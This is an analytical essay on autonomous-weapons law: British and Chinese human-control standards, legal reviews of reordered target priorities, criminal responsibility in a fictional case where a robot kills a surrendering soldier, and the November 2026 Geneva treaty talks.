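Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can meet this requirement by setting the weapon's operating limits beforehand, without watching it in real time. A commander who loads a cautious priority list before a mission might therefore comply even if she has no further contact with the robot. The government has said that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. This commitment may rule out very little, because British doctrine of 2017 described an autonomous system as one that understands higher-level intent, which is more than the American definition requires. In June 2026, British officials were reportedly considering a looser policy on who chooses targets.

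China set out a different test in a 2022 paper for the United Nations weapons talks. The paper described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout their task, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Many analysts think a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, so a working off switch would keep a weapon out of that category. China considers other weapons acceptable if they remain under human control and people can suspend them at any time.

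The British test depends more on what people do before a mission, while the Chinese test depends more on whether they can stop it once it has begun. A robot with a cautious priority ranking that can't be stopped because its communications are jammed could satisfy British policy but not China's description of an acceptable weapon. A robot that people can reliably shut off would not be unacceptable under the Chinese test even if its ranking were reckless, though its commander might struggle to defend that ranking under the British test. Each government interprets its own policy, and neither has published a rule on who may reorder a weapon's objectives.

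### Whether a reordered list is a new weapon

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of any new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. Each country reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result, and no international inspector checks it. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires legal review when the Pentagon acquires or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

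The Red Cross's 2006 guide to these reviews covers weapons modified since an earlier review. The guide doesn't settle how much software has to change to require a new review, and the length of the edit is a poor measure. If a commander swaps the top two priorities, capture and stopping, the robot might advance on an enemy fighter instead of firing at him. Both actions are lawful, so she has changed the robot's tactics but probably hasn't created a new weapon.

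If someone changed the ranking to give the robot's survival strict priority, a cornered robot would shoot at anyone who might conceivably be hostile, unless a separate rule about doubtful targets blocked the shot. The gun, the cameras and most of the code would be the same, but lawyers could no longer rely on their earlier conclusion that soldiers could use the robot lawfully. The change should require a new review even if it only moves one line of code.

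Lawyers can't review every list separately, and a commander can't wait for them each time she reorders one. The lawyers could instead approve a range of lists in advance, with conditions that no list may weaken, such as the filter for surrendering people. The commander could then choose any list within that range, and the robot would reject any other. This would also give the Pentagon's reviewers a clearer way to judge whether a change is substantial.

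A learned controller makes this harder because engineers can change its priorities without editing a list. Retraining it on more night-time scenes might improve its vision and also make it quicker to fire. Testers would have to compare its behaviour before and after retraining, and lawyers would need those results to decide whether their earlier review still applied.

### Criminal responsibility at the crossing

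In this fictional case, a planner with authority over the operator ranks the robot's survival high on its list of priorities because the platoon can't replace the robot. The programmer has told the army that the surrender filter misses one surrender in 20 at night. An enemy soldier wades across, drops his rifle and raises his hands, but the filter doesn't detect them. The operator presses stop as soon as she sees his hands, but the order arrives a second too late, and the robot kills him.

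Killing a soldier who has surrendered is a war crime, but criminal courts generally also require a guilty state of mind. Under the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, a person must usually intend the death or know that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. None of the three people intended this death or knew it would happen. Some courts accept recklessness for certain war crimes, which would make the planner's knowledge of the filter's failures more important. The United States has not joined the International Criminal Court, but it can prosecute its own soldiers under military law.

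Command responsibility lets a court punish superiors for crimes committed by forces under their effective control if the superiors knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The doctrine is hard to apply to combat robots because it depends on a subordinate's crime, and a machine cannot commit one.

| Person | Result under command responsibility | A change that would make the person easier to blame |
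|---|---|---|
| Planner | Not responsible, because no one under her command committed a crime | She sends the robot out unchanged after it has killed several people who were surrendering |
| Programmer | Not responsible, because he has no authority over the soldiers | He hides the filter's failure rate from the army |
| Operator | Not responsible, because the robot is not a subordinate in law | She sees the raised hands in time and deliberately lets the robot fire |

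If the operator deliberately let the robot fire, a court could treat her as having used it to kill the man. The planner could then be responsible for a subordinate's crime if she should have known what the operator would do and failed to prevent it. The programmer could face charges for his own deception, but not as a commander.

The people who approve a whole fleet may know more about future deaths than the planner of one mission. If one person in five surrenders, as in the earlier example, each encounter has a 1% chance of ending in this kind of killing. The planner can reasonably expect a single encounter to pass without one, but over 500 independent encounters the chance of at least one is more than 99%. A court might still doubt that a statistic amounts to knowledge about any particular death, but the people who approved the fleet would find it hard to claim that they did not expect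 any.

### The responsibility gap

Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be blamed for some killings by autonomous weapons, because the programmer may have disclosed the weapon's limits, the commander couldn't control what it chose, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Accountability is still among treaty campaigners' main concerns, and in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three organisations warn that these weapons could erode it.

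The usual reply is that people decide to build and deploy every weapon, so a commander who sends out a robot she can't predict is at fault for sending it. This reply works well when she has ignored test results or used the robot outside its approved conditions. It works less well when engineers tested the robot properly, she followed their advice, and it failed in a way no one could reasonably have foreseen, because a court that convicted her would be punishing her for bad luck.

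Such gaps also occur with weapons that people fire. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had followed its rules, and the British inquiry traced the deaths to several causes. Requiring a person to fire the weapon would therefore not ensure that someone was guilty. But autonomy probably makes such gaps more common, because it removes the person whose decision to fire a court would examine first.

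An army could name a responsible person for each part of the ranking before the mission, as an advance control directive would. But it might name whoever is easiest to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over a "moral crumple zone". An operator with a three-second delay would be one if she had to answer for every shot. She should answer only for what she could have stopped, and the planner should answer for the ranks, whether the planner chose them or left them at a default.

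Even when nobody is guilty of a crime, a state is responsible for its armed forces' violations of the law of war and may owe compensation. Commanders can also discipline soldiers for negligence that falls short of a war crime. These measures provide some accountability in practice, though the dead man's family may reasonably feel that a payment does not give them justice.

### The treaty talks of November 2026

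The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. At a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, its members agreed to spend another two years on autonomous weapons, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A group of government experts will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

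Members decide by consensus, so a few opponents can stop a proposal that most support. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and the members agreed on "develop" instead.

| Participant | Position on new rules |
|---|---|
| United States | Opposed legally binding rules |
| Russia | Opposed legally binding rules and reportedly drew out the talks |
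| Treaty supporters, about 100 states | Wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty |
| Red Cross | Wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with limits on the rest |

LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) attributes its account of Russia's tactics to the *Guardian*. It also lists Ukraine among the countries that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one, although Ukraine depends heavily on drones that can keep working under jamming.

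In October, 163 states backed a United Nations committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, but fewer supported a binding treaty. Anews reports that the UN's disarmament chief called the November mandate a "significant achievement" and told reporters that a binding agreement was still possible. The Red Cross regretted what it considered a missed opportunity. Human Rights Watch and its partners had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty because they feared that armies would adopt the weapons faster than governments could agree on rules.

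The Red Cross proposal to bar autonomous weapons from targeting people would remove the hardest ranking problem at the crossing, which is whether the robot should rank its own survival above capturing the man. The robot could still defend the platoon against drones or wake the soldiers when someone approached. But it could not stop an armed man without a human decision, which is a real disadvantage while the platoon sleeps.

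The talks have given more attention to deactivation than to ranking. In 2022 and 2023, the United States, Britain and several allies proposed measures that included self-deactivation mechanisms for weapons. In its 2023 report, the expert group called for limits on the types of targets and on how long, where and at what scale a weapon operates. Neither text ranks a weapon's objectives or specifies when a live order must override one loaded earlier. The experts agreed on further elements of an instrument before the November conference, but news coverage focused on whether the rules would be binding and gave few details of their content.

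Countries might agree more easily on a rule that robots must obey stop orders than on a rule about how robots rank their priorities. A government can demonstrate that its robot obeys a stop order without revealing much about its software. To prove how the robot ranks capture, survival and attack, the government might have to show inspectors the robot's code and a mission's secret rules of engagement, and it could still load a different ranking the next day.
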